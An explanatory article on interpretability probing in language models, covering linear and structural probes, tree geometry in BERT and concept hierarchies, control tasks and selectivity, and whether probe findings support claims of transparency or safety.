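# Does finding structure inside an AI model show that it is transparent or safe?

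## What a probe is, and the argument from probes to safety

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained AI models. One of its most common tools is the probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers a large model computes on the way to its output and predicts some property from them, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true. Researchers have used probes to find a good deal of structure inside language models, including tree-like arrangements of words, concepts and reasoning steps. They often present such findings as progress towards AI systems that people can understand and keep safe. The argument from these findings to that progress depends on several further claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

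### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. At this stage the token "bank" gets the same list in every sentence. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention step that brings in information from other tokens, so that in "the river burst its bank" the numbers for "bank" depend on "river". A second step, the multi-layer perceptron, transforms each token's numbers separately.

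Neither step throws the old list away. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result of layer ℓ as a running sum (leaving out some rescaling):

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + perceptron update

The list h(ℓ) at one token is an activation. It typically holds thousands of numbers, and researchers treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again.

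Nobody decides in advance what the numbers in a model's middle layers, called activations, stand for. Training adjusts the model to improve its predictions of the next token, and the activations are whatever that process produces. Researchers therefore need a measuring instrument to find out what the activations represent.

### Training and testing a probe

To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property, a layer and a token position, runs the model on a collection of texts, and saves the activation x for each text together with a label y: 1 if the text has the property, 0 if it does not. A linear probe then predicts the probability of a 1 as

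p = sigmoid(w · x + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and w · x is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts this sum, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any total z to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to fit the predicted probabilities to the labels as closely as possible, without changing the large model. Geometrically, w is a direction in the activation space, and the probe measures how far x lies along it.

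In a made-up example with two numbers per activation, the texts are film reviews and y = 1 marks a favourable one. Three favourable reviews give the activations (3, 1), (2, 0) and (4, 1), and three unfavourable ones give (1, 3), (0, 2) and (1, 4). The first number is larger in every favourable activation, and the unfavourable activations are the same pairs reversed. Training therefore gives two weights of equal size and opposite sign, with b = 0. If w = (1, −1), z is the first number minus the second.

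The probe now meets six reviews that played no part in its training.

| Held-out review | Activation | z | Predicted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | (5, 2) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Favourable | (3, 2) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Favourable | (2, 2.5) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Unfavourable | (2, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Unfavourable | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Unfavourable | (3, 5) | −2 | 0.12 |

If the researcher counts every p above 0.5 as "favourable", the probe gets four of the six reviews right. With a cut-off of 0.7 it gets five right, missing one favourable review but raising no false alarms. With a cut-off of 0.35 it also gets five right, catching every favourable review but raising one false alarm. The probe's accuracy thus depends on the choice of cut-off, which has little to do with the activations.

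AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", removes that choice. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The table has nine pairs of a favourable and an unfavourable review. The favourable reviews at z = 3 and z = 1 each rank above all three unfavourable ones, while the one at −0.5 ranks above two and below the one at 0.5. The favourable review ranks higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Google's *ROC and AUC* explains that random guessing would score 0.5, and that at 1.0 every positive case ranks above every negative one. Medicine also uses AUROC to judge diagnostic tests. Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982 that it is equivalent to an established statistic based on ranks, as *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* recounts. This is why counting pairs gives the same answer as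 measuring the area under the curve.

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks positive examples above negative ones. Using the detector in safety work also requires choosing a cut-off score, and if what it detects is rare, most of its alarms may be false even with an AUROC of 0.99.

The held-out reviews matter more in real work than in the toy example. With two numbers per activation, a straight line can separate only some arrangements of points. With several thousand numbers per activation and a few hundred texts, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss, so a perfect score on the training texts would mean nothing. The standard definition of success therefore uses new examples. A property is decodable from a layer if a probe can predict it from activations in that layer that were not used to train the probe.

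There are two reasons to use such a simple classifier. The first is that a more powerful probe could compute the property itself from partial information, so its success would reveal less about the activations. The second is the linear representation hypothesis, a conjecture that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace part of the hypothesis's appeal to a 2013 observation that the step from the word vector for "king" to the one for "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". They also list exceptions, such as some models' representation of the days of the week in a circle. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

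The choice of labels can also decide the outcome. Lee and colleagues describe how Nanda and others trained linear probes on a small model that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the standpoint of the player to move, accuracy on the same model rose to 99 per cent at the fourth of its seven layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear structure, such as "the model represents X", is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

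### Where probing came from

The name "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, though some computational linguists had trained similar classifiers a year earlier. Alain and Bengio studied networks that classify images, and compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout a system to measure its temperature without disturbing it. In one experiment they trained a separate linear probe on the output of each main block of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. On images outside the training set, the probes' error was 99 per cent at the raw input and 94 per cent after the first block, then fell at almost every block to reach 31 per cent after the last.

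That pattern needs an explanation, because a layer can only pass on or lose the information it receives about the image. Alain and Bengio proposed that the network distils this information into a form that a simple classifier can use. They compared a picture of a lion with the same file printed as raw computer code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person would recognise the danger in time only from the picture. Linear probes measure this kind of accessibility. Alain and Bengio also noted that a researcher can insert a probe anywhere in the network and test whether information about any chosen factor is present at that point, even if the factor is unrelated to the network's own task.

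Probing spread quickly through language research, especially between 2016 and 2019, and now sits between two other ways of studying a model. One is to give the model many prompts and score only its outputs. Such tests take little effort and work even when the model's internals are inaccessible, but two models can give identical replies through quite different computations, and one may depend on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar input. The other is mechanistic work, in which researchers try to trace the computation step by step and confirm each step by changing it and observing the effect. This gives the strongest explanations, but it is slow and often incomplete, and most current methods explain the choice of a single token, while the behaviour of interest may span hundreds.

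Probing examines the inside of a model without changing it. Barez and colleagues class its results as correlational, and their definition of mechanistic interpretability excludes probing on its own. They recommend probing for triage, comparing layers, and generating hypotheses that other methods can test.

### Five claims between a probe and a safe model

Suppose a probe succeeds. The route from there to safety runs through five claims:

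1. A structure is decodable from the model's activations.
2. The structure belongs to the model.
3. The model uses the structure.
4. Knowing the structure makes the model transparent.
5. The model is therefore safe, or at least safer.

For example, many language models refuse requests for help with crime, and a probe may predict from a middle layer whether the model is about to refuse. The claim that refusal is decodable from that layer reports a measurement. It rests on the statistical premises that the researcher tested the probe on new prompts, the labels were right, and the score was clearly better than guessing.

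The claim that the structure belongs to the model needs the extra premise that the probe's score exceeds what the text, the probe and an untrained network would yield on their own. Harmful requests contain words like "bomb" and "steal", so a classifier given only the words might do as well as one given the activations. Training may also contribute less than it seems. Alain and Bengio tested a small untrained network with random weights, designed to recognise handwritten digits, and found that the error of their probes still fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent as they moved through the layers.

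The premise that a model uses the information a probe finds is a causal one. It requires that the activations that predict refusal also help cause it, so that changing them changes what the model does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places such questions on a ladder taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Associations are on the bottom rung, the effects of interventions are on the second, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, are on the third. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on the next. On this account, an accurate probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal.

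Unlike the first three claims, the claim about transparency involves people, because it concerns how much of a model's behaviour the known structure explains, and to whom. A structure can be real, and the model can use it, but it may explain only a small part of what the model does, or only a few specialists may understand it.

An argument for safety also needs premises about the world outside the model. Whoever makes it has to specify the harm and the conditions, then show that knowing about the structure prevents that harm, perhaps because engineers repair a fault or a monitor stops a dangerous reply. Understanding alone is not enough, because a person can know exactly why a machine is dangerous without making it less so. Calling a model "safer" is a weaker claim than calling it "safe", and requires showing only an improvement over what people would have done without the finding.

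Not all of the five claims depend on every claim before them. A developer who wants an alarm for dangerous requests may not care whether the model uses the information that triggers it, as long as the alarm is reliable. Barez and colleagues make this point about safety filters, whose purpose is to detect. This argument goes from decodability to safety without relying on transparency, but it needs a different premise, that the probe will keep working on the inputs it receives in deployment, including inputs from people trying to defeat it.

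Few researchers assert the whole chain. More often, a paper argues for one or two of the claims and only hints at a later one. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on language models that were finding paths through small tree diagrams. The probes recovered how deep each point lay in the tree and how far apart two points were, and deleting the matching part of the activations lowered the models' accuracy. These results are evidence for decodability and use, though the paper acknowledges that the trees were small and that the causal effect could have other explanations. Its introduction also calls the work a key step towards understanding how networks compute, which it says matters for efforts to "align, monitor, and control increasingly-advanced AI systems". The experiments cover tree paths, mathematics problems and a benchmark of hierarchical tasks, but not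 monitoring or control.

Such a sentence is reasonable, since authors have to say why their work matters. But a hurried reader can mistake the motive for a result, and the field's usual vocabulary makes this easier. Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing what each method could establish with what the wording implied. In about half of the claims (47 to 54 per cent, depending on how conventional phrases are treated), the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. The gap was widest in 23 claims, where papers typically used verbs such as "encodes" to describe evidence from probing or similar methods. The percentage is rough, because language models did most of the labelling and agreed only moderately with one another about how strong a given wording was. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to unsettled terminology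 and warn against treating it as a sign that the findings are wrong.

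## How a tree can be found in a model's activations

A probe for a yes-or-no property, such as whether a film review is favourable, needs only one direction in activation space. A tree is harder to look for because it relates many items at once. Researchers therefore describe the tree by the distances between its nodes and the distance of each node from the root, which they can compare with distances between points and from an origin in activation space.

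### A tree as a set of distances

Grammar is the classic case. In a dependency parse, one word of the sentence is the root and every other word hangs from another word. Hewitt's informal essay *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". Here "was" is the root, "chef" hangs from "was", "went" from "chef", "to" from "went" and "store" from "to". The path length between two words is the number of links between them, so "chef" is 1 away from "was" and "store" is 4 away, even though "store" and "was" are next to each other in the sentence. These distances reflect the sentence's meaning, since the chef was out of food, not the store.

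The path lengths between all pairs of words are enough to rebuild the tree, because two words are linked exactly when their path length is 1. The only thing missing is which of two linked words hangs from the other. Depth, the number of links between a word and the root, shows this, because the deeper word hangs from the shallower one. So if a model arranged the words of a sentence as points whose distances matched the path lengths, anyone could rebuild the tree from the points.

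### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, turned this idea into a test. Activations carry much besides grammar, so there is no reason to expect the raw distances between them to match a parse. The probe first applies a matrix B, a grid of weights that converts an activation of about a thousand numbers into a new list of k numbers, each of them a weighted sum of the old ones. Training chooses B so that, for any two words i and j with activations x_i and x_j,

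|B(x_i − x_j)|² ≈ path length between i and j

The bars stand for ordinary straight-line length. Training reduces the gap between the two sides, averaged over all pairs of words in a sentence and summed over thousands of sentences. A separate probe with its own matrix fits |B x_i|² to the depth of word i.

The test is strict because it uses the same matrix, B, for every sentence instead of fitting one to each parse. B can succeed on new sentences only if the model represents their trees in the same subspace and in the same way.

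Hewitt and Manning applied the probe to ELMo and BERT, which were leading language models at the time but are small by present standards. Neither model had been trained on parse trees. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with a parse for each sentence. To score the distance probe, they connected the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance, then counted how many of its links also appeared in the treebank's parse. They also computed a rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted distances rank the word pairs in exactly the same order as the treebank's parse does.

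Baselines show what these scores would be without any learned grammar. One links each word to the next in a chain. Another uses ELMo's initial word vectors, which don't depend on the surrounding sentence, and a third blends those vectors with their neighbours', giving nearby words more weight. The most demanding baseline passes the initial vectors through a network of the same type and size as ELMo's first layer, but with random weights.

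| Representation | Links recovered | Rank correlation, distance | Root found | Rank correlation, depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbours | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% | 0.27 |
| ELMo word vectors, no context | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Blend of nearby word vectors | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Untrained network | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% | 0.87 |
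| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% | 0.89 |

The chain gets nearly half the links right because so many English words attach to a neighbour. BERT-large's score of 82.5 per cent should therefore be compared with the untrained network's 59.8 per cent, since that network's trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. As far as this probe can measure, training added almost 23 points.

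The probe is also deliberately limited. Hewitt and Manning accept that a deep neural network trained on the same activations would almost certainly parse better, but they wanted to test a stricter claim, that the distance between every pair of words follows the tree. Hewitt's essay gives a small example with four sentences that put more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe's trees contained errors no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but the subject and verb stayed close together in all four.

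### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because squaring worked considerably better in practice, but they left the reason as an open question. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave a mathematical explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, and a four-node tree is enough to show it.

Take a root R with three children, C1, C2 and C3. Each child is 1 away from the root, and any two children are 2 apart, since the path between them goes through the root. With squared distances, these points fit perfectly:

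- R = (0, 0, 0)
- C1 = (1, 0, 0)
- C2 = (0, 1, 0)
- C3 = (0, 0, 1)

The squared distance from R to any child is 1, and between any two children it is 1² + 1² = 2.

No arrangement works with plain distances, in any number of dimensions. C1 and C2 must be 2 apart while each is only 1 from R, so R has to be exactly halfway along the straight line between them. R must also be halfway between C1 and C3, for the same reason. C2 and C3 are then both at the point directly opposite C1, so the distance between them is 0 when it should be 2. The tree's distances can only be approximated. For example, if the children form a triangle with sides of 2 and the root is at its centre, the root is about 1.15 from each child instead of 1. Coenen and colleagues note that the only trees that fit plain distances exactly are chains without branches.

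The squared version works for every tree. If the root is at the origin and each further node is placed one unit from its parent, in a direction perpendicular to all the directions used so far, then a path of m links consists of m perpendicular steps. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between its ends is m. For the same reason, a node's squared distance from the origin equals its depth. Biologists use the same construction for evolutionary trees, whose links differ in length. In *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings* (2016), a link of length w becomes a step of length √w, so two species on links of lengths w1 and w2 from a common ancestor are √(w1 + w2) apart.

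A probe fitted to plain distances would therefore have some error even if the model represented every parse perfectly, and nobody could distinguish that error from a fault in the model. With squared distances, a perfect score is possible, so any remaining error has some other cause. The model may lack part of the tree or encode it in a form that B cannot extract, or the treebank's parse may differ from the structure the model has learned.

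A probe can also fail because it has too few dimensions. The exact arrangement needs a new direction for every link in the tree, so a 50-word sentence needs 49 dimensions, and a probe with only 10 (k = 10) would fail on it however good the activations were. Hewitt and Manning found that accuracy stopped improving once k reached 64 or 128 for all three models. They didn't explain this similarity, but the size of the trees may be part of the reason, since the models were all given the same sentences.

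The recovered links and the rank correlations depend only on the order of the predicted distances, so taking the square root of every distance leaves them unchanged. A high score on these measures therefore means that the probe orders the pairs well, which is a weaker result than getting the path lengths right.

Coenen and colleagues measured the lengths of the links in BERT-large, using Hewitt and Manning's matrix. The average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to about 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation. An exact fit would make every squared length 1. Links to adverbial clauses were among the shortest, and links within fixed multi-word expressions were among the longest. Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT represents something quantitative about grammar that a dependency parse leaves out. The pattern could also come from the probe, which has to compromise across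 all relations. Average lengths alone don't show which explanation is right.

An exact arrangement exists for every tree, including wrong ones, so a B that fits one sentence's parse shows very little. A network can also produce an approximate arrangement without elaborate coordination. Coenen and colleagues point out that random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so placing each new node a random unit step from its parent gives roughly the right distances.

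### Trees of concepts

An owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal. This tree belongs to no particular sentence. It orders categories from broad to narrow, and a model might use it whenever one of them comes up. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed that a narrower concept is the broader one plus a perpendicular step:

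bird = animal + (a step perpendicular to animal)

The argument starts from a language model's last operation. The model stores one vector for each token in its vocabulary. It scores a token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final activation (multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding the products). The token's probability is proportional to e raised to the score. Adding a vector v to the activation therefore changes each token's score by the dot product of v with that token's vector.

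Park and colleagues then define what it means for a vector to represent "animal". Adding the vector to the final activation in any context must make an animal word more likely as the next token, without changing the relative probabilities within certain other concepts. These include concepts that can vary independently of the target, as the language of a text can vary independently of the sex of the person it describes. They also include all narrower concepts, so the animal vector may not favour birds over mammals. The condition on narrower concepts, which an earlier version of the definition lacked, produces the right angle.

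Suppose the stored vectors are (1, 1) for "owl", (1, −1) for "dog" and (0, 0) for "oak". Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the scores of "owl" and "dog" by 1 each and leaves "oak" unchanged. Both animals become more likely, and the odds between them stay the same. Adding (1, 0.5) instead would raise "owl" by 1.5 and "dog" by only 0.5, which multiplies the odds of "owl" against "dog" by e, about 2.7. That vector mixes "animal" with "bird", so it doesn't meet the definition of an animal vector.

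In this example the vector for "bird" is (1, 1), which has a dot product of 2 with "owl" and 0 with the other two words. Subtracting the vector for "animal", (1, 0), leaves (0, 1), which is perpendicular to it. The same method gives (1, −1) for "mammal", so the step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, −1). Both steps are perpendicular to "animal", but they point in opposite directions. This differs from the exact layout of a parse tree, where the steps from one parent to its children are also perpendicular to one another.

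Park and colleagues prove that whenever vectors meeting the definition exist, the difference between a narrower concept's vector and a broader concept's vector is perpendicular to the broader one. Successive steps down the tree, such as animal to bird and bird to owl, are also perpendicular to each other. Squared lengths therefore add up along a branch, much as in the parse-tree layout, though the steps need not be equally long. The theorem does not establish whether a real model contains such vectors, and Park and colleagues expect training to produce them only approximately.

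It also depends on a choice of coordinates. Stretching a drawing in one direction changes its angles, and whether two vectors are perpendicular likewise depends on the scale of each axis. Park and colleagues use a transformation called whitening, which centres the stored vectors on zero and rescales the space until they vary equally in every direction. When they only centred the vectors of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, the predicted right angles did not appear.

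They tested the account on Gemma-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, using categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. For Gemma, 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories had at least 50 words each in the model's vocabulary. For each category, they used 70 per cent of the words to estimate a direction along which those words had similar values and stood apart from the rest. On a scale where a member should score 1 and an outsider 0, the remaining words in the category scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the stored vectors among the words, the remaining words also scored about 0.

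Park and colleagues also tested whether the directions behave as the definition requires. They added the direction from "plant" to "animal" and compared the scores of word pairs. The log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.13 on average, while those of reptile words against mammal words changed by −0.06. Two other sets of categories gave similar contrasts. However, the change for reptile–mammal pairs had a standard deviation of 1.22, enough to multiply or divide a pair's odds by more than three, while the definition requires no change. These figures are calculated from the stored vectors and don't depend on the text the model is reading, so they describe the model's last step and not the processing before it.

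The evidence for the right angles is more contested. The predicted angles were close to 90 degrees, but two unrelated vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. As a control, Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the right angle disappeared. Lee and colleagues object that this would happen with or without a hierarchy. If c is the narrower concept and r is a random one nearly perpendicular to it, the dot product of (c − r) with r is roughly −|r|², which is far from zero for any r. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that the same geometry appears almost everywhere, even where it should not.

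Overlap between categories can also create right angles, as Park and colleagues show. In the smallest case, a narrow category contains one word with vector a, and a broad category contains that word and another with vector b. If the average of its words represents each category, the narrow one is a and the broad one is (a + b)/2. Their difference is (a − b)/2, and its dot product with the broad vector is (|a|² − |b|²)/4, which is zero whenever a and b are equally long, even if the words are unrelated. To break up the overlap, Park and colleagues drew a separate 70 per cent sample of words for every category. The right angles remained with the real vectors, but with shuffled vectors the cosine was around −0.2, where 0 means perpendicular.

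This last control and a simpler comparison between sibling categories are both more informative than the random parents. The vectors for "bird" and "mammal" pointed in clearly similar directions, as they should if both contain the vector for "animal". After shuffling, the vectors for sibling categories were close to perpendicular. Overlap cannot explain the similarity, since few words belong to both categories. The measurements are good evidence that related categories share a component, and weaker evidence for the exact right angles. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive approximately this geometry from how often words appear near one another in text.

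### Grammar, concepts and steps of reasoning

Papers use "hierarchy" for the grammar of a sentence, for an order of concepts and, more recently, for the steps of a reasoning process. These trees connect different things, so finding them requires different probes.

| Hierarchy | What the tree connects | Where the tree comes from | What the probe fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | The words of one sentence | A parse, different for each sentence | Path lengths and depths, with one matrix for all sentences |
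| Concepts | Categories, or things and their categories | A fixed catalogue such as WordNet | A direction for each category, or a map from the narrower item to the broader |
| Steps of reasoning | The states a model passes through in a task | The structure of the task | Path lengths and depths between steps |

Park and colleagues' method for concepts works only in the model's final layer and only for single-token words. This excludes facts such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. For this reason, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, fit maps in the middle layers from an item to its parent category.

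Reasoning looks closer to grammar, and Dawes and colleagues use distance and depth probes for it. But a word has one position in its parse tree, while a model searching a tree may go down a branch and then return to the same node. Several activations from different moments then represent one node. A good distance probe should put them all in the same place, even though the text before each one is different.

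A single activation can hold more than one of these structures, because each may take up its own subspace. Coenen and colleagues found signs of this in BERT. They trained a second matrix to group uses of a word by meaning, so that uses of "bark" for the sound a dog makes would be close together and apart from its other uses. The directions this matrix used were close to perpendicular to those used by the grammar probe.

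Success with one kind of tree is therefore no evidence for another. In "The owl frightened the other birds", "owl" and "birds" both hang from the verb, so their path length is 2, as it would be for "clerk" and "judges" in a sentence of that shape. A probe that read only grammar would not use the fact that an owl is a bird. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* tested whether probes rely only on grammar by training them on ordinary sentences and then giving them grammatical sentences made of invented words. The average share of links recovered by one probe fell by 15.4 percentage points, and with another probe, BERT's relative advantage over a baseline shrank by 53 per cent. The probes' results on ordinary sentences therefore depended at least partly on familiar words.

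## Whether the structure comes from the model, the probe or the text

A probe can predict a property from a model's activations even if the model contributed little to the result. The probe is a trained classifier, so it may have learned the task from its own labels. A probe trained on the activations of an untrained network of the same design might get the same score. The property may also be predictable from the words of the text, so that a classifier without access to the activations would do equally well. Researchers have devised controls for all of these possibilities, though they disagree about what some of the controls measure.

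### What a probe can memorise

A probe can be trained to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. Most English words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word "table" from an activation only has to memorise that "table" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurately a probe could label words by this kind of memorising. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so if "table" was assigned "adverb", every "table" counted as an adverb. Each tag was about as common as in the real data.

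They called this a control task. A language model cannot have learned the tags in training, because Hewitt and Liang made them up afterwards. A probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity compares the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang calculated it for the first layer of ELMo, using linear probes and small neural networks with one hidden layer. They also restricted each kind of probe, limiting the linear one to ten dimensions and the network to ten hidden units.

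| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the large network also learned nearly all the random ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags is little evidence about ELMo. Cutting the network to ten units lowered that accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point and nearly quadrupled its selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was then the most popular way to limit what a probe can learn, did not reliably increase selectivity.

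The results for grammar trees were less reassuring. The probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control task replaced grammar with a random rule for each vocabulary word, which attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The nearest equivalent of a linear probe scored 89.0 per cent on real grammar and 82.4 per cent on the random rules, a selectivity of 6.6. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3 and 93.0 per cent, so it learned the random rules slightly better than the grammar. It was still more accurate than the simpler probe on real grammar, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that the simpler probe cannot extract some of the information about trees. A researcher studying trees may therefore have to accept lower selectivity to find all the information the model holds about them.

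Selectivity can also change how two layers compare. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on a network that passed ELMo's word vectors through random weights. Judged by accuracy, the second layer seems to have added almost nothing, but its selectivity was 31.4, against 20.6 for the random network. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that a word's identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely on something else, such as a representation of the part of speech itself.

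High selectivity does not show that a model's later layers contributed anything, because the random network scored 20.6 without having learned anything about combining words in context. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the standard check on a probe, and write that a high value indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That may be true of ELMo's word vectors, which came from training.

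### Objections to control tasks

Scores on a control task seem to depend on the representation as well as the probe, although the task is designed so that success comes from the probe alone. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy in Hewitt and Liang's figures gives the same kind of linear probe a control score of 75.7 per cent on the random network, 71.2 on ELMo's first layer and 65.2 on its second.

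*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that extracts parts of speech by prompting the language model, without a separately trained classifier. The method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the same paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation cannot contain information about random tags. An activation that identifies the word does contain this information, because the word determines the tag.

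Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to penalising memorisation at all. The best solution to the control task is a look-up table, so choosing probes for their selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. But people, too, have to memorise a lot about individual words. The control task also removes ambiguity, because it gives each word only one random tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English.

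These objections make it hard to use selectivity to measure what a model represents, but they matter less when selectivity is used as a warning. If a probe can learn 93 per cent of a set of arbitrary labels, it could have learned the real labels in the same way, so the researcher needs other evidence.

A control task is most useful when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the result. All 50 real probes in the main analysis had a higher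 AUROC than their controls, so they were detecting more than position. The average gap was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, the two models studied.

### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues also have a more basic objection, which concerns what it means for activations to "contain" information. They measure it as mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one thing that comes from knowing another:

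I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

T is the label, such as a part of speech, and R is the activation. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. For parts of speech in the English data, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and the best probe reduced this to 0.23 bits using BERT's activations.

A model computes its activations from the text, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. If different sentences always give different activations, which Pimentel and colleagues consider a mild assumption, the activations also contain no less, because the sentence could in principle be recovered from them. In that case "BERT contains information about grammar" is true, but the same is true of the typed sentence and of any untrained network that gives different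 sentences different activations.

If probing should measure mutual information, researchers should use the most powerful probe they can train, since a weaker one only underestimates the information. On this view, there is also no difference between a probe that finds the structure and one that learns the task.

Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the best. They compared BERT with fastText, a method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's activations gave more information about parts of speech than fastText's vectors did in only five of eleven languages. They gave more information about grammatical relations in all eleven, but the gain was at most 12 per cent of the original uncertainty.

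That percentage understates BERT's contribution. In English, where the contribution was largest, fastText left 1.00 of the original 4.48 bits of uncertainty unexplained, and BERT left 0.45. BERT therefore removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained after accounting for each word on its own.

BERT should never give less information than fastText, because an activation identifies its word and the word determines the fastText vector. Yet in Turkish, one of the six languages in which BERT did no better, the estimate was 0.13 bits lower. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of learning from a limited number of examples. Even these experiments therefore measured how easily a probe could extract the information as well as how much there was.

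Defenders of probing reply that they always meant to measure how easily information can be extracted. Alain and Bengio made the same point by comparing a picture of a lion with the picture's raw file. Pimentel and colleagues accept this reading but say that ease of extraction needs a precise definition, which the number of layers in a probe does not provide.

Researchers can measure ease in more than one way. In an earlier study by Zhang and Bowman, described by Hewitt and Liang, trained and untrained networks scored almost equally well on parts of speech, but the trained networks did much better when the probe was given fewer examples. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov proposed measuring description length, the number of bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already had the activations. If a probe has to memorise every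 word, the description length is high even if the probe is accurate. They argue that description length, unlike selectivity, does not depend on careful tuning of the probe.

Another argument for linear probes is that they measure how easily the model itself can use a feature. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, point out that important parts of a transformer are linear. Attention passes information from one token to another through a weighted sum, and the step that converts the last activation into scores for the next token also uses a weighted sum. For either step to use a feature, the feature must lie in the same few directions in every context, so a linear probe can find it too.

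Researchers trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic (where numbers wrap around, as on a clock) and replaced its linear output step with a small neural network. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 per cent. In other training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and linear probes succeeded. With a non-linear output, the model could therefore solve the task without making the answer readable by a linear probe.

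The experiment supports using linear probes on models with linear outputs, but the theorem behind it assumes that a linear step can read the feature. Transformers also contain nonlinear perceptron steps, which can use information that a linear probe misses. Even when a linear step could read a feature, the model may not use it that way.

### Random networks as a control

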